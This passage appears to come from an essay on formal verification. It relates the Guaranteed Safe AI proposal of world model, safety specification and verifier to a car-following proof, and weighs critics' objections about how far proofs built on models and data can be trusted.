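A broader research programme faces the same problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using three components to give AI systems safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the car-following proof, the hybrid program is the world model, the requirement that the gap never become negative is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

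Critics of this programme argue that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model describes it correctly. They argue that self-driving cars are a comparatively easy case, with lives and a great deal of money at stake, yet manufacturers do not sell them with a formal guarantee that they will not crash. They add that a prediction needs accurate data about the starting state as well as correct rules. The car-following shield needs only a gap, two speeds and a few limits, but a wrong speed reading or a hidden box can still defeat it. A model of how a new virus affects the human body would need far more data, much of which nobody knows how to collect.

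Such guarantees may still be possible despite this comparison, because a world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. The car-following model allows the leading car any acceleration between two limits, so the proof covers every driver who stays within them. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach could use similar limits where precise prediction is not possible. But the limits must be wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to leave the system a useful action. Engineers can find such limits for a leading car on a motorway from the physics of tyres and brakes. A child at the roadside is physically able to sprint into the road, so any narrower limit depends on a judgement about how children behave.
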